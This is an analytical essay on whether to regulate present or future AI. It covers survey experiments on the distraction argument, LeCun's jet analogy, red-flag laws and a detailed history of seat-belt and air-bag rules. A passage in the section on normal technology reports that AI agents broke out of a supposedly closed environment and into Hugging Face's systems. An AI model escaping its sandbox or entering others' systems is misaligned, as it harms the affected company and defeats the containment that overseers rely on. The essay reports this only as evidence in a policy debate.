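The claim that attention to future AI displaces action on present AI is often called the distraction argument. *Big bang, low bar* examines a version from 2023, when the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords also found that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation.

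This is a claim about cause and effect, and for some time people on both sides argued about it without much evidence. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of it in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

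One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

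The existential headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument held for individuals, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of the immediate risks. They had these effects:

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
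|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
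| Impact if they occur | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and they adjust p-values upwards when they test many hypotheses, since some will look true by chance. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69. Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what distraction would produce, though only one of those six is statistically significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, just missed the 0.05 threshold.

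Hoes and Gilardi did not find that fall again in the larger third experiment, which is a good reason to discount it. But the third experiment had no British participants, and its participants rated every statement, whereas those in the second had rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. A small effect in Britain remains possible. The paper's title claims more than its results support, and Hoes and Gilardi call those results mixed. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

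Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms than the existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the two kinds about equal in impact, which is surprising because few things could have a greater impact than the end of humanity.

### When people have to choose

Hoes and Gilardi's main measures let participants rate every danger highly, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues made participants choose between messages. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of the 15 questions showed four messages, and participants picked the most and least compelling. Anyone who completed the survey saw each message about three times, alongside different messages.

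Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, so people were not ignoring every message about catastrophe.

Each theme had only three messages. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for its theme. Without it, people picked mental-health messages as the best about as often as the worst. Different existential messages might have done better too, though probably not well enough to match the messages about jobs.

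These results suggest that talk of extinction has not captured the public's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of prominent warnings about extinction and rose only in August 2025, with news of suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who take extinction seriously, and they recommend talking about jobs and children because they hope it will create public demand for laws that also reduce the severe risks. If they are right, attention to present harms may do more to bring about rules on future AI than warnings about future AI.

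Their paper also contains a reason not to rely too much on public opinion. In their survey of five countries, people ranked AI well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. When the public cares little about an issue, officials and organised interests mostly decide the policy on it. Legislators could then be preoccupied with superintelligence while most voters worried about their jobs, and surveys of voters would not show this.

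### Money and legislators' time

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into premises about institutions. According to the argument, talk of existential risk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, allows companies to steer it towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist. For each effect, they ask whether it occurred, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the concern about existential risk.

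Their evidence on attention and funding comes largely from a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady as warnings about extinction spread, and that organisations working on present harms were still raising money. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. This rules out a collapse in funding, but it can't show what the organisations would have received without the warnings. ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything to do with AI, which could have hidden a modest loss.

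Legislators' time is harder to study. Suppose a committee has 20 days for hearings on AI and spends 16 of them on present systems. Alarm about superintelligence then cuts the share for present systems to half. If the total stays at 20 days, present AI gets 10, six fewer than before. But if the alarm also leads the committee to spend 40 days on AI, present AI gets 20, four more than before. Members could rate both dangers nine out of ten in either case, so an opinion experiment could not distinguish the two outcomes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals that leaves open how institutions set agendas and direct regulators' attention.

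Government actions in the first years after the warnings give partial evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as severe risks. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised systems. Swoboda and colleagues cite both as signs that politicians were still paying attention to present problems. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so readers may want to check the choice of examples. The veto shows Newsom's view, but California's legislators had already spent time on the bill.

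The best example on the other side is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk covered dangers linked to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as climate summits put warming ahead of habitat loss. That is reasonable if domestic lawmakers take up the remaining problems. A better test would compare the numbers of hearings, bills and regulatory staff over several years in places where warnings about extinction were prominent and places where they were not.

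Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, used to make the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared in 2025, he wrote that the argument had been wrong and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion, which the paper studied, from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and thought the fear about coalitions had not come true either. In his view, people concerned with AI ethics and people concerned with catastrophic risk had often benefited from each other's work since the executive order of 2023, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

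How much the two causes compete probably depends on the rule. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist, since removing prejudice from training data may do a lot to reduce present harms but little to prevent extinction. But a duty to tell the victims of a break-in would help a hospital whose computers an AI agent entered this year, and it would apply to more capable agents later without a new law.

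## The case for waiting until a technology exists

A legislator who writes safety rules for future AI must describe a safe version of something nobody has built. Some people think this cannot be done well and that safety rules should be based on working designs and observed results. They also cite the history of transport to support their view.

### Jets in 1925

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In an October 2023 interview with the Financial Times, reposted by Today in the Markets, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that regulating the leading AI models would be like regulating the jet airline industry in 1925, before anyone had invented jet aircraft. He thought it far too early to debate existential risk, since nobody yet knew how to design a machine that learned as well as a cat.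 Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* explains that he chose a cat because it has a mental model of the physical world, a memory, some ability to reason and an ability to plan.

LeCun's reasoning starts from how jets became safe. Engineers built and flew them, found out what went wrong and changed the design. The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two of them broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked, and concluded that repeated flights had weakened the pressurised cabin. Airliners had no pressurised cabins in 1925, so a rule written that year could not have included a test for one. It would have dealt with the aircraft people knew, which had propellers and often fabric wings.

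LeCun thinks the same is true of AI that matches human intelligence. In his view, researchers still lack several of the ideas they need to build it, so anyone who writes a safety rule for it now is guessing. Earlier in 2023 he told journalists that turbojets had eventually become "incredibly reliable and safe", and that AI would too, 21st Century Chronicle reported.

LeCun also thought early rules would do harm. In PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*, he calls regulating AI research and development "incredibly counterproductive" and accuses its supporters of wanting regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. His own employer was building large models and would have had to follow such rules, so he had an interest in the outcome too.

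Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us* objected that LeCun said nothing about biased image generators or disinformation. That is a fair complaint about the interview, but it does little to weaken his jet comparison, which concerns systems that nobody has built. Someone could accept that comparison and still want rules for existing AI, similar to seat belt requirements for cars.

A bigger problem with LeCun's comparison is that Britain already regulated aircraft in 1925, long before passenger jets. It had required passenger aircraft to hold certificates of airworthiness since 1919. When the second Comet broke up in 1954, the government withdrew the jet's certificate, which kept the remaining Comets on the ground. The officials who introduced certificates knew nothing about pressurised cabins, but they had created a power that later officials could use on jets. LeCun's comparison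 is a good argument against writing detailed technical standards early, but a much weaker one against setting up an inspectorate.

### Seat belts in 1908

Jon Decker, the president of the Viante Foundation, applied similar reasoning to the seat belt in a 2023 article for RealClearMarkets. Ford introduced the Model T, the first mass-produced American car, in 1908, about five decades before the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed the modern belt. Decker argued that no government could have imagined the belt, and that people as worried as today's AI "doomsayers" would have banned cars until they were safe. He thinks regulators who try to remove the risks of AI in advance will delay the engineers who would otherwise invent its equivalent of the seat belt.

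Decker is probably right that an official in 1908 would not have designed Bohlin's belt. But governments rarely invent the devices they require. They can wait for an engineer to invent one and make every manufacturer fit it, or they can require a result, such as a limit on the force that reaches a passenger's head, and let engineers work out how to achieve it. Officials could also take useful steps that needed no invention, as Britain did when it began to register cars and license drivers under an Act of 1903.

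Decker's argument gives no reason to leave seat belts optional once they exist. The argument therefore does not conflict with the seat-belt comparison, which concerns protections people already know about. The two would conflict only if nobody had yet found any such protection for AI.

### Red flags in 1865

People who warn against early regulation often cite the red-flag laws. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, gives the usual version. When the motor car was new, the law required a man with a red flag to walk in front of it, which limited the car to walking pace. On this account, regulators feared runaway horses and applied the remedy for that old danger to a machine that didn't pose it.

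The British Acts tell a more complicated story:

| Act | Speed limit, country and town | Person on foot | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 10 and 5 mph | None | Road locomotives, in practice steam engines |
| 1865 | 4 and 2 mph | At least 60 yards ahead, with a red flag | The same |
| 1878 | 4 and 2 mph | At least 20 yards ahead, no flag | The same |
| 1896 | 14 mph, or less where authorities chose | None | A new class of vehicles under 3 tons |

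The "locomotives" of 1865 were mostly agricultural engines that ploughed fields and hauled wagons, and they could weigh 14 tons and fill a narrow lane. Parliament dropped the flag requirement from national law in 1878, eight years before Karl Benz patented his motor car, although some counties kept it without the legal power to do so. Early motorists were therefore held back mainly by the 4 mph limit, the requirement that a man walk ahead, and a legal definition so broad that it treated a light car as a traction engine.

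British law did real harm by holding light cars to walking pace until 1896, while French and German engineers were developing them in the 1880s and early 1890s. But Parliament had written the rule for a machine that was already on the roads, without trying to predict the motor car, and then took ten years after Benz's patent to notice that the rule no longer fitted. The story is better evidence for narrow definitions and regular review than for waiting.

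AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) dates the British law correctly and lists three ways it failed. The law kept people from benefiting from faster travel, dealt with a loss of control that was less likely with an engine than with a horse, and left people unprepared for fast vehicles when it ended, so more of them were hurt.

The loss of speed is the best supported of these. On control, the 1865 Act required the man with the flag to warn riders and help horses get past, so Parliament was at least partly worried about a new danger, the way horses would react to an engine. The post gives no casualty figures for the claim about unprepared pedestrians, and a limit of 14 mph was still well below the speed of a galloping horse. The post is sounder on AI, where it warns that officials may govern language models with methods developed for older and more predictable data-analysis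 software. British lawmakers made roughly the same mistake with the light car.

### The costs of delay

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, two policy analysts who have testified to Congress about AI, argue in the Washington Examiner that delaying a technology can cause deaths. In 2017 Congress considered two bills that would have set a national framework for driverless cars. Both failed after safety groups warned that the public would become "crash test dummies". From 2018 to 2024, more than 278,000 people died in US motor vehicle crashes. Frazier and Thierer believe that driverless cars are now far safer than human drivers, and that getting them onto the roads sooner would have saved many lives. They call the victims of such caution an "invisible graveyard", because nobody can identify the people the technology would have saved.

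They think legislators are about to repeat the mistake with AI. By their count, American legislators were considering more than 1,500 AI proposals in April 2026, on subjects from bias to robot taxes. Many would forbid things that are already illegal, and there is little evidence that many others would do any good. Their principle is "Real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance."

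The 278,000 figure covers all road deaths, and Frazier and Thierer concede that they cannot blame opponents for every one, since even a successful bill would have put driverless cars on the roads gradually. Still, when a new product would replace a more dangerous one, delaying it harms people. How much this matters for AI depends on the product. Delaying software that finds tumours earlier than doctors do could also lead to deaths. The argument is harder to apply to a teenager's companion chatbot, because it is harder to say what dangerous thing the chatbot replaces.

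Frazier and Thierer's example also doesn't quite support waiting. They blame Congress for not passing the 2017 bills, which dealt with a technology that had barely reached the road. They want early laws that help a technology spread. For AI, they would start by barring states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models. If Congress did this without passing safety rules of its own, no state could act on a danger even if real-world results revealed one.

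John Chisholm's *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, published in October 2026, argues that general law should govern AI in the meantime. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had made up. Chisholm thinks thousands of judges deciding real disputes will learn more than a legislature imagining hypothetical ones. He doubts that commercial aviation would have developed quickly if the Wright brothers had faced today's regulators.

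Chisholm allows a rule before anyone is hurt if lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to it. The seat-belt comparison depends on nearly the same conditions. A compulsory audit of hiring software could meet his conditions, because a rejected applicant rarely has the evidence to sue.

### Resilience instead of forecasts

The most developed case for building policy on experience is the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades and under human control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, and they expect the last two stages to be slow. Electric power had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after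 Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not safely let them learn by trial and error.

If AI spreads this slowly, regulators have time to see what it does. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a list of four ways to govern a new technology from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens. Risk analysis and precaution work before harm occurs, while liability and resilience work mainly after it. Like Marchant and Stevens, they think risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly, because people can't easily discover its risks before they use it. Liability suits AI better, though courts may struggle to establish what caused a harm.

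They prefer resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, which requires preparation but not an exact forecast. Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a persuasive email to an accountant. The model can't distinguish fraud from marketing, so a rule requiring it to refuse to help with fraud will often fail. An email filter, a browser that blocks fake websites and a trained accountant all offer protection, whether the criminal uses a current model, a future one or none.

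Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. They support several "no regret" policies that would help however AI develops, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose licences to build powerful models, which they think would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few companies. They would rather promote competition and open models. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they want governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

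Narayanan and Kapoor view the regulation of small drones very differently from Chisholm. He complains that American rules still generally require operators to keep their drones in sight, which holds back deliveries of medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the 2016 rules made the law clear and that drone use then grew rapidly. Both accounts can be true, since a rule can help an industry start and restrict it later.

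A review on Jotwell notes that the normal-technology argument does not apply to laws against the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments must regulate dangerous uses as they appear, as American regulators did when they added trading curbs after automated trades apparently contributed to a brief stock market crash in 2010. So on present AI, they largely agree with people who use the seat-belt comparison.

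Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is easier to challenge on future AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A more specific difficulty is that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from what was supposed to be a closed environment. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks come mainly from the use of AI rather than its development, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly argued that rules should concern what AI does in the real world, not how it performs on tests. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a system will have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, but nobody had decided to trust OpenAI's agents with this task. Better defences at Hugging Face, which Narayanan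 and Kapoor would recommend, might have stopped the agents, but so might a rule about how OpenAI contained them.

### Whether the argument expires

The jet comparison depends on the technology not existing yet, so it should weaken as the technology arrives. In 2023 LeCun said that AI models could not plan or really reason. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Work like this requires reasoning and planning in any ordinary sense of the words.

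LeCun, who now chairs AMI Labs, had partly allowed for this. He said in Seoul that October that AI excels at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). The physical world is much less predictable. He pointed out that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can and no car can drive itself everywhere, so by his standard AI may still be behind a cat.

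But the cat is a poor standard for deciding when to regulate. An AI system can do harm, such as breaking into a company's computers, without understanding the physical world, just as an aeroplane can crash without flying the way a bird does. Safety rules should depend on what a system can do and who could get hurt. By 2026, AI agents could do things that called for rules, whether or not they learned like animals.

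LeCun does not think the break-ins are a reason for alarm. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying that the agents did exactly what people had asked, that the sandboxes (closed environments) meant to hold them were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable". Bengio does see reason for alarm in the state of AI. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he asks for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls.

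Even if LeCun is right about the cause, his diagnosis undermines the case for waiting. If engineers already know how to build a sandbox that doesn't leak, and a company failed to build one, then containment is like a seat belt, a known protection that a manufacturer left out. A government could require it without predicting anything about superintelligence. In April 2026 LeCun himself said it "might be dangerous" for AI systems to act when they cannot predict the consequences (Brown University, 2026), and he thinks today's systems do this.

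LeCun has also changed how he compares AI to aircraft. In 2025 he said that AI would become safe as aeroplanes had, through careful engineering and regulation, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. In Seoul he said that developing AI is safer than building jets if people set proper safety standards (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He didn't say that governments should write those standards, and he still opposed slowing development. But people can set standards that make AI safe only if somebody already knows how to write them.

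The original argument still largely holds for systems far beyond those of 2026. Nobody can write a detailed specification for a safe superintelligence, and Dario Amodei, who wants strict rules for powerful AI, agrees that developers could have learned little about dangerous AI by studying the models of 2023. But a government might not have enough time to act once such a system existed. Regulators had longer with jet aircraft. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in 1930, a jet aircraft first flew in 1939, and the Comet carried its first paying passengers in 1952. A regulator who waited for a working design still had more than a decade to prepare for passenger flights.

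LeCun expects AI to allow similar time, because he thinks it will improve gradually in many fields rather than become superhuman all at once. Recent experience gives some reason to doubt that people will see the next step coming. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. That mistake was harmless, but a similar one about an AI system's ability to attack computer networks could leave regulators no time to write a rule before the first serious harm.

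## What seat-belt law did and how long it took

Most American drivers did not wear a seat belt until about 1991, 35 years after carmakers first offered belts as an option. For years, the rule that put belts in cars did little because most people left them unfastened, and the United States needed several different laws to reduce injuries. The seat-belt comparison leaves out this history by treating the belt as a device that reduces injuries once a government requires it.

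### From an option to a federal standard

Ford and Chrysler began offering lap belts, which cross only the hips, on some 1956 models, according to *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American vehicle standards. In 1959 Volvo made Nils Bohlin's three-point belt, which also crosses the chest, standard in the front seats of cars it sold in Sweden. American Volvo buyers got it in 1963.

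The states acted before Congress did. In 1961 Wisconsin required front lap belts in new cars, and New York required anchorages that owners could attach belts to. About half the states had such laws by 1964. The share of new American cars with front lap belts rose from 20 percent in 1960 to 80 percent in 1964 and almost 100 percent in 1965.

In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles. One of the first, Standard 208, took effect on 1 January 1968 and required a lap belt at every seat of a new car. It also required a shoulder belt in front if a dummy wearing only a lap belt could reach the frame above the windscreen. Nearly all new cars had had front lap belts for three years by then, so the federal requirement for those belts confirmed what the states and the industry had already done.

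Seat-belt law had more effect where carmakers had moved slowly. Only 26 percent of 1973 cars had three-point front belts. NHTSA then amended the standard to require them from September 1973, and all 1974 cars had them.

### New cars only

Standard 208 applied only to newly built cars. The owner of a 1955 Chevrolet without belts could go on driving it, and federal law did not require the owner or General Motors to add any. Congress provided for recalls of vehicles with unsafe flaws, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) explains, but regulators did not treat an old car's lack of belts as such a flaw. NHTSA followed the same approach when it required three-point belts in the back seats of new cars from December 1989. Owners of older cars could retrofit them with a kit but did not have to.

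The seat-belt comparison is therefore misleading unless "existing cars" means the ordinary kind of car, with a human driver, rather than the cars already on the road. The equivalent AI rule would cover the next chatbot or the next version of a company's hiring software but exempt earlier versions, much as transitional provisions in some AI laws do. People who want the law to change AI systems already in use may be right, but they need a different argument, because they are asking for more than American belt standards provided.

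A rule for new cars takes effect slowly. Suppose a country has 100 million cars, and each year people scrap the 10 million oldest and buy 10 million new ones. A year after a belt rule begins, 10 percent of cars have belts. Half have them after five years, and all have them after ten. Real fleets take longer, because some people keep their cars for decades. According to Kahane's figures, 29 percent of the cars on American roads had three-point front belts in 1975, 52 percent in 1978 and 87 percent in 1985, more than a decade after the rule.

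### Fitting belts and wearing them

A belt does nothing for someone who is sitting on it. From 1976 NHTSA sent observers to American cities to count how many drivers were wearing belts of any kind, and for several years the figure fell while the number of cars with modern belts rose:

| Year | Cars on the road with three-point front belts | Drivers wearing a belt |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 36% | 19% |
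| 1979 | 59% | 11% |
| 1982 | 75% | 11% |
| 1984 | 83% | 14% |
| 1987 | 91% | 42% |

The counts began too late to show how many people wore belts before the 1968 standard. But even if nobody did, a decade of requiring belts in cars had raised use by only 11 percentage points.

In December 1970, the Australian state of Victoria became one of the first places to require people to wear a belt if their car had one. New York was the first American state to do so, on 1 December 1984. By 1987 such laws had taken effect in 29 states, including the ten most populous, and belt use among drivers had tripled. Every state except New Hampshire had a law by 1995. Use reached 86 percent in 2012, after years of advertising and police campaigns, though that figure comes from a newer survey that also counts front passengers.

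Laws on wearing belts worked faster because they applied to people. New York's law covered drivers of ten-year-old cars as well as new ones from the day it took effect. Kahane calculated how risky the average vehicle on the road was in each year, leaving out changes in roads, drivers and medicine. The risk declined gradually for half a century, except for one abrupt drop between 1984 and 1988. In those years the states passed their laws, and millions of people began to use belts that had been in their cars for years.

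This suggests how AI law could cover systems already in use. A rule that employers must check their hiring software for bias would apply to software they installed years ago, just as New York's law applied to old cars. But New York could rely on belts that earlier rules had required in cars. If the software's developer had provided no way to check it, the employer would be unable to comply, like a driver whose car had no belt.

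### How many lives belts saved

Early studies found that lap belts reduced deaths or serious injuries by 35 to 78 percent. Researchers suspected that the higher figures were too high. People who wore belts also tended to drive more carefully, so they had milder crashes, and some people who were unhurt claimed to have been wearing a belt when they had not.

Comparing two people in the same crash is a better way to measure a belt's effect, because careful driving can't explain a difference between them. Kahane describes NHTSA's study of cars that carried a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom died. When neither wore a belt, 16,503 drivers and 16,786 passengers died, a ratio of 0.98. When only the driver wore a three-point belt, 288 drivers and 589 passengers died, a ratio of 0.49. The belt therefore cut the driver's risk of death by about half.

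After combining this result with others, NHTSA estimated that belts reduce deaths by 45 percent for people in the front seats of cars and by 60 percent in pickups, vans and SUVs. Belts help most in rollovers, where they prevent 74 percent of deaths, mainly by keeping people inside the vehicle. They prevent only 10 percent when another vehicle hits the side where the person is sitting. A lap belt alone reduces deaths in the front seats of cars by 27 percent.

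Kahane estimates that seat belts saved 329,715 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012, more than all the other vehicle safety technologies in the study combined. Energy-absorbing steering columns came second, with 79,989. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2015 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2016) estimates that belts saved 13,941 lives that year, and that another 2,804 people would have lived if everyone had worn one.

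These estimates count the lives saved by belts, whether or not the law put the belts there. Kahane's total includes people whose belts were optional extras in 1960, and carmakers would presumably have fitted some belts without any law. The total also depends on what other safety technology cars are assumed to have. For 2012, Kahane estimates that belts saved 15,485 lives, while NHTSA's official count is 12,174. Kahane's figure is higher because it assumes cars without newer technology, such as electronic systems that prevent skids, and so includes lives that belts would have saved in the additional crashes. Both figures are large, and the cost was modest. All the federal safety standards together added about $839, or 4 percent, to the price of an average 2001 car. The comparison's premise that belts are effective and affordable is well supported.

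### Whether drivers took more risks

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety rules had not reduced road deaths overall, because drivers who felt safer drove less carefully. Economists call this effect risk compensation. It is plausible, since few people would drive as fast if their steering wheel had a spike in the middle. Researchers can test for it by looking at deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Belts don't protect them, so if belts make people drive more dangerously, those deaths should rise.

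Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on belt use in every American state to test whether people drive less carefully when they wear seat belts, an effect called risk compensation. States passed their laws in different years, so Cohen and Einav could compare changes in states with new laws to changes in states without them. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by significantly less than NHTSA had estimated, and found no significant support for risk compensation.

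*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it from 1997 to 2019. It distinguished between primary laws, which let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and secondary laws, which let them issue a fine only after stopping the driver for something else. Primary laws reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5 to 9 percent. Secondary laws had weaker effects, which disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

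Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise in the main results. They rose in a few alternative versions of the analysis, including three of the four that gave more weight to populous states, in which a change from a secondary to a primary law was associated with more of these deaths. Some drivers may therefore have become a little more reckless, but Peltzman's claim that this cancelled out the benefit is very unlikely to be true.

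NHTSA's 45 percent is the benefit to one person of wearing a belt. The reduction of 5 to 9 percent is smaller because it measures the effect of a law, which changes the behaviour of only some people. Others already wear belts, and a few never will. If a law raised use from 50 to 70 percent, and the new wearers were as likely to crash as everyone else, deaths would fall by about 12 percent. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the people most likely to crash are often the last to buckle up. Similarly, a safeguard that works well in an AI company's tests could achieve much less once the law requires it, if the most dangerous users avoid it.

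### A rule ahead of the market

Because so few people wore belts, NHTSA looked for passive restraints, such as air bags and belts that move into place by themselves, which protect people without any action on their part. NHTSA announced in 1969 that it was considering a rule requiring them, and its first proposal would have taken effect in January 1972. Engineers had tested air bags, but no carmaker sold them to the public. The Regulatory Review's *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions* quotes legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, who wrote that NHTSA's rules in this period "pushed the industry into uncomfortable territory". The air-bag rule is therefore a closer parallel to rules for future AI than the belt rule is.

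NHTSA postponed the requirement several times. In the meantime it ruled that, from September 1973, new cars without passive restraints must have an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. The interlock was an inexpensive way to get people to wear belts, but many drivers hated it. In October 1974, after about 14 months, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it, and a four-to-eight-second warning replaced it. The public bought only 10,281 cars with air bags in the 1974 and 1975 model years, and carmakers then stopped offering them until the mid-1980s.

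In 1977 NHTSA issued another rule, which would have required passive restraints in all new cars by the 1984 model year. It revoked the rule in 1981, under a new president. Carmakers planned to comply mostly with automatic belts that people could detach, and NHTSA doubted that people would leave them attached. Insurance companies, including State Farm, sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the revocation was "arbitrary and capricious". The Court said that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should have explained why it did not require air bags instead. Five of the nine justices also thought NHTSA had dismissed the belts too quickly. The Court ordered NHTSA to consider the matter properly, but did not order it to require air bags.

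NHTSA issued a new rule in July 1984, after what the Justice Department later described as nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation. The rule required carmakers to phase passive restraints into new cars over several years from September 1986. NHTSA would drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the country's population passed sufficiently strict laws on wearing seat belts by April 1989. Carmakers then campaigned for such laws, partly to avoid the more expensive requirement. The states never met the condition, so the requirement stayed in place, but the belt laws that carmakers helped to pass saved lives.

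At first carmakers mostly chose automatic belts, as NHTSA had expected in 1981. Its doubts about them turned out to be right for one design but not the other. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked parked cars in 1987, more than 99 percent of the 253 with automatic three-point belts had belts that someone had unbuckled, which turned them into ordinary manual belts. But more than 95 percent of the 753 with automatic belts that crossed only the chest still had them connected. Buyers preferred air bags, and by the 1997 model year, 28 years after NHTSA's first announcement, every new car had two of them along with ordinary three-point belts.

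NHTSA had also expected too much of air bags. In 1974 it predicted that they would reduce deaths by 32 percent and save 9,000 lives a year, and in 1977 it raised the predicted reduction to 40 percent. Air bags protected dummies in head-on crashes at 35 miles an hour, so analysts assumed that they would prevent nearly every death in frontal crashes up to that speed. By 1984 two analysts had each reviewed about 800 real deaths and concluded that air bags would probably not have helped in roughly three-quarters of them. NHTSA cut its forecast to 20 percent and 4,570 lives. According to Kahane, air bags reduced driver deaths by about 12 percent and saved 2,930 lives in 2012. The benefit was substantial, but less than a third of what NHTSA had used to justify the rule in the 1970s.

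### Children and the first air bags

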